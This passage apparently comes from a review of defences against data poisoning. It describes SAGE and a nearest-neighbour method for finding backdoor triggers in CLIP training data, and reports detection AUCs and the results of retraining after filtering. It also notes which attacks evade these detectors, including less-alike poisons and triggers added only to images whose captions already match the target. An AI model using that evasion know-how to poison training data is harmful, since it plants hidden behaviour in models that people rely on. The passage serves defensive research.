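SAGE needs some confirmed poisons to start from, and these are difficult to find. In one study cited by Han and colleagues, professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisons of this kind. Han and colleagues didn't test SAGE against an attacker who makes the poisoned images less alike, which would undermine the comparison with known examples.

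### Cleaning an encoder's training data

Huang and colleagues use neighbours to clean CLIP's training data, which pairs images with captions instead of class labels. They train a model on the suspect data, then measure how far each image's features are from those of its k-th nearest neighbour in a random batch. Images with the same trigger lie close together but far from everything else. If one image in 10,000 is poisoned, a batch of about 1,000 rarely contains two, so a poisoned image's neighbours are almost always clean and distant.

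Across ten poisoning attacks, this distance had an AUC of at least 96.8% with a convolutional encoder and between 69.2% and 99.7% with a transformer encoder. The hardest attack for both encoders added the trigger only to images whose captions already mentioned the target. Since the defender controls the training, Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with the convolutional encoder and then training any other model on what remains.

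They then used a related score, which compares an image's distance with those of its neighbours, to remove the most suspicious 10% of the data, and retrained the convolutional model. Most attacks then succeeded less than 1% of the time, and clean accuracy hardly changed. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, removing 10% discards about 1,000 clean images for every poisoned one. This does little harm with CC3M, partly because many of its outliers are useless anyway, such as placeholders for images that are no longer available.
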